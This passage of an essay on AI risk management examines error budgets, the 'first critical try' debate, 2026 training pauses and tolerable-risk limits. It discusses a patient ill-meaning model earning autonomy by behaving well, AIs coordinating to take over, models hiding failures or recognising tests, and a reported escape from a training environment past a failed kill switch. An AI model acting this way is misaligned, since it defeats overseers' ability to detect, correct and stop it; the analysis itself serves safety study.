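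Under the rule that Telukunta and colleagues propose, unspent budget earns the agents more autonomy, which makes this problem worse. Suppose the fleet spends a year filling in forms and uses only 100 of its 1,000 failures each month, so the company lets the agents pay suppliers. None of the fleet's 12 million past decisions was a payment, so n is zero for payments and the 3/n bound is undefined. The agents' good record has led the company to accept a danger on which it has no data. If the payments go well for a few months, the rule widens the agents' scope again. The agents lose autonomy only as failures use up the budget, and even a disastrous payment counts as just one failure.

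A patient, ill-meaning model would do well under this rule. Good behaviour on small things is exactly what earns it access to large ones.

Telukunta and colleagues recognize a version of the problem. The easier a company makes it to deploy agents, the more agents it will have, and the number of pairs that can affect each other grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. They want companies to expand human oversight along with deployment and to replay real traffic through the whole fleet in simulation.

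### How much careful engineering restores

Companies can introduce a new model gradually. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported. The invented company could give a new model 10% of its decisions for three days, or about 10,000 in total. Over that many decisions, the old model would fail about 5 times and a worse new model about 20, so the company would probably notice before the other 90% of its decisions were at risk. This restores the assumption of a stable system for common failures, and it limits how many agents can fail together. But a catastrophe with a 1 in 100 million chance per decision would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up in the trial.

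Diverse safeguards restore part of the independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, points out that two protection systems are less likely to fail together if they measure different physical quantities or use different power sources. A comparable safeguard for the company is a check that involves no language model, such as a payment limit that the bank enforces. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even a simple program will repeat an agent's mistake if both read the same faulty data. And if the people who wrote the limit misunderstood what the agents needed to do, the bank will enforce the wrong limit.

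Even independent safeguards protect less well against an attacker than you would expect from their failure rates. An attacker who can see which safeguard blocked an attempt can work on them one at a time, so the chance of getting past all of them is no longer the product of their individual failure rates.

Retesting a system after every change ensures that the evidence applies to the current version. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use models like GPT-6 Astra internally. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. New tests therefore restore stability only for the situations they cover, and only if the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the tests.

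The company could also repair the autonomy rule by keeping a separate record for each permission. A year of filling in forms well would then let the agents fill in more forms, but it wouldn't count towards payments, and a person would approve each payment at first. This would work well for payment errors that happen every week, but after a year the record would still provide almost no evidence about errors that happen once in 100 million payments.

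## Failures that leave no second try

A company that loses a year's revenue to a rare payment error may go bankrupt, but other companies can find out what happened and fix their own systems. An error budget relies on somebody being there afterwards to count the failure and do better, and nobody is there after an existential failure.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose that running advanced AI carries a 1% chance of an existential failure each year. The chance of getting through n years is

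(1 − 0.01)^n

which comes to 99% for one year, 60% for 50 years and 37% for 100. The developers would be within a yearly budget of 1% the whole time. The invented fleet can also fail 1,000 times a month for 50 years, but after those 600,000 failures the company is still in business, because it could repair each one.

A lifetime allowance that never refills fits an existential risk better. Suppose people accept a 5% total chance of an existential failure. A 1% yearly risk uses that up in about five years, because 0.99^5 is about 95%. If five companies each run a separate 1% yearly risk, they use it up in one year, so no company can tell how much is left by looking only at its own systems.

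Repeated risk doesn't have to end in ruin, though. If the first year's risk is p, and each year's risk is r times the last, the total risk over all future years is roughly

p / (1 − r)

as long as the answer is small. Starting from 1%, the totals are:

| Yearly risk | Chance of an existential failure, ever |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 100% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 9.5% |
| Falls by 20% a year | 4.9% |
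| Halves every year | 2.0% |

A 5% lifetime allowance could therefore last forever if the risk started at 1% a year and people cut it by a fifth every year. A yearly budget gives them no reason to cut it, because it allows another 1% every January. They also can't tell from the record whether the risk is falling, because the record is clean either way.

### Why there may be only one try

An error budget is an example of the usual way to deal with danger, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that this can't work for existential risks. He pointed out that people developed their habits for handling danger by dealing with things like car accidents, epidemics and world wars, all of which left survivors.

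Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AI in 2022. He wrote that people have to align AI (give it aims that are safe for humans) on the "first critical try", which is the first time one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. People can learn from weaker systems before then, but they can't start again if they get the critical try badly wrong.

Critics objected that AI developers get plenty of tries, since most AI failures do little harm. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its borders after the First World War. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and learn from it, but France had only one try at the war. Its generals expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German army for at least three days, long enough to move French troops into place.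 The Germans got through too quickly, and France fell before anyone could use the lesson.

Having a way to make repairs doesn't guarantee a second try either. In November 1982, NASA's engineers radioed a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years, to stop its battery from draining too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. The invented company would face the same danger if its agents could change the system that reverses their decisions. One bad change there would use up one failure out of 1,000, and the company could no longer undo the others.

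The argument assumes that any test people can be sure of surviving involves an AI that can't kill them, while the case they care about involves one that can. Yudkowsky writes, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." An AI that reasons well may also know which situation it is in and behave accordingly.

Engineers sometimes get a new machine right without a full rehearsal. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes former colleagues who built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA craft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The component worked, even though they couldn't test it there first. They knew exactly what it had to do and what conditions it would meet. They also had models that predicted its behaviour from its parts, and they checked those predictions against measurements from many laboratory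 tests.

Byrnes thinks AI needs engineering of this standard and that developers are far from achieving it. Nobody can even write the specification, because an AI that founds and runs a company, for example, would work mostly on tasks that nobody has yet imagined.

Developers could instead make AI more capable a little at a time and check that nothing terrible happens. Byrnes compares this to a worry among physicists on the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a full-sized bomb might do that, setting off bombs a tenth and then two tenths as large doesn't make it safe. That seems right if the only result anyone records is that no catastrophe happened. But physicists can also use a small explosion to check their calculations about a large one, and how much they learn depends on how good a theory connects the two.

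### Critical tries that people might pass or avoid

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this but finds it less alarming. He points out that existential risks never allow a second try, and that many everyday risks don't either. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. The need to succeed on the first try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely, and showing that it is likely takes a separate argument.

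Carlsmith adds that people can learn from less severe failures, for example by studying an AI caught trying to take over. People have also done some very complicated things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in situations that were similar enough but less dangerous. Those who worry about the first critical try usually doubt that AI developers can find such situations.

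People might also avoid some critical tries altogether. Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What the AIs could do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
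| Short-term correlation | Many AIs could disempower people by seeking power separately at about the same time | Very hard, since stopping communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any single AI get the first kind. The second is harder to prevent because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs, which could join it. It is also difficult to keep them apart: the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposedly isolated. The short-term kind needs no contact between the AIs, because a war or natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity in the same week.

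Carlsmith argues that a plan to have AIs restrain one another can lower the chance of failure. Yudkowsky replies that such a plan is part of the single try, because if the whole plan fails, everyone is dead. That is true, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's point.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often shifts from this claim to a different one, that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures, including an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. He also argues that developers train AI continuously as it improves, so they don't have to make one drastic jump from weak systems to strong ones.

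Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so everyday failures won't force them to solve it. The invented company could keep its fleet under 1,000 failures a month for years without making any progress on alignment.

### How much carries over

In the comments under *Irretrievability*, several people argue about whether Yudkowsky's critics have misread him. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems, and his critics accept that a bad enough failure is final. They disagree about how much of what works on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones.

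Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher and one of those critics, calls this a quantitative disagreement. He thinks each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially lower that chance. In his view, this repeats a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can deal with the problem from then on. Another commenter doubts that the process would end with that handover, because those AIs would build successors, and every generation would have to turn out well.

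*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that much of what works on one model carries over to the next. Developers only need methods that carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on. The methods that worked on GPT-3, a much earlier OpenAI model, don't need to work on GPT-5.4.

Some invented numbers show why that might help. Suppose there are 20 steps between today's AI and superintelligence, and at each step the old methods have a 95% chance of still working. The chance that they work at all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. But if people can recover from a failure at any of the first 17 steps, the methods only have to work the first time at the last three, and the chance of that is 0.95^3, or 86%. Gradual progress makes survival much more likely in this example, but still leaves a 14% chance of losing everything. People also may not know which steps are the last three.

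All this assumes that people notice the failures they could recover from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who now works there, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it's needed. If a developer catches an AI deceiving people in a test and trains it to pass the test, the AI may become more honest or better at not getting caught. The developer would see fewer failures either way.

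One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin* thinks Anthropic's published risk reports give less assurance about its newer models than about its older ones. The evidence so far seems to favour Christiano and Marks on failures that are visible at each step. It is much less informative about failures that an AI has a reason to hide, and those matter most for a first critical try.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes something close to an error budget. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, engineers could treat the rest as they treat faulty parts, and use the aligned ones to contain them. This could work well if the AIs fail independently, but badly if they are copies that fail together. Another commenter suggests aiming for about 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes replies that a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track might be only 10% reliable in cold rain.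 The share of aligned AIs in a data centre could fall in the same way once they met untested conditions.

### Stopping after an incident and before one

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026, and most of those pauses look like a budget freeze. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a new OpenAI rule, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

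On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of its restricted training environment through a gap in the network's filtering. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. This was a milder version of what happened to Viking 1, because people could still fix it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

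These pauses were stricter than an ordinary freeze because a single incident could trigger them. But they were possible only because the incidents were survivable. OpenAI's rule allows up to an hour between detection and pause, enough time for the invented fleet to make about 1,400 decisions. That delay is fine for agents that misread dates, but it might be far too long for a system that could copy itself to other companies' computers.

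In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision, but the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" first. A team with an error budget would have carried on because nothing had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic had set a condition for starting.

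Such a delay can put a developer behind its competitors because, as Amodei notes, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also only as useful as the condition for ending it, and here Anthropic both set that condition and decided when it had been met.

### Limits set in advance

Other industries often state such a condition as a probability. The figures below for refineries, NASA and the atomic bomb come from the engineer writing for MIRI, and those for reactors come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety standards.

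| Activity | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Refinery work | About 1 in 10,000 a year that a given hazard kills someone |
| American nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year of damage to the core, 1 in 100,000 of a large release |
| Crewed NASA mission | 1 in 270 of killing the crew |
| First atomic bomb | 3 in a million of igniting the atmosphere |

The last was the personal limit of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who decided he would leave if the chance turned out to be higher.

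Most of these limits apply to each year or each mission, so in a sense they renew. Four hundred reactors that only just met the American limit would together have about a 4% chance each year of at least one damaged core. Societies can accept that because a damaged core needn't release much radiation, and engineers can study the accident afterwards. NASA can accept a high risk because its astronauts know the odds and choose to fly. These reasons don't apply to an accident that would endanger everyone on Earth and that nobody could study afterwards, so Compton's limit is the closest comparison for superintelligence.

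In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The MIRI engineer admits the comparison is rough, since the survey figure covers a whole field over all time and leaves out the benefits of AI. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. At best, the two together would reduce 5% to 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

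The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate the risk from AI this precisely. Superintelligence has none of the accident records that refineries have built up over decades. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk above 3 in a million would take a million trials without a catastrophe. Compton's colleagues could calculate the answer from known physics, while the AI experts were giving opinions. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* itself warns against regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

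This is a strong objection to any developer who claims to have met such a limit, but a weaker reason for ignoring the limit. Showing that a risk is low enough takes a very good estimate, but a rough one can show that it is far too high. If the experts' 5% is a hundred times too high, the real risk is still about 170 times what Compton would accept.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, try to supply better estimates by updating them continually from an AI system's behaviour. They define risk R as expected harm, set a fixed budget B for it, and aim for

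P(R stays within B for the next T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of breaking the budget that the operators will tolerate. Unlike an error budget, B is a ceiling on present danger, so past failures don't spend it and a new month doesn't restore it. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that nobody can observe R directly, and that their guarantees need well-calibrated estimates. Nobody can check the calibration of an estimate for something that can happen only once. A ceiling on present danger also doesn't limit the total. If it allows a 1% chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving 50 years is back to 60%.

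Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case doesn't have to include a number, but it must state its assumptions, so outsiders can challenge them before anyone runs the system. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before its staff start using a research model and another before release. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments and testing, two of the principles Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The MIRI engineer also wants developers to publish the risk that remains after all their precautions. In 2025 he knew of no major AI company that had done so.

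A safety case for a weak model can rest on what the model cannot do, which people can test fairly directly. Once a model could take over if it tried, the case has to rest on what it would choose to do. Carlsmith places the first critical try at that point, and the developer would have to write the case without having seen a model in that position.
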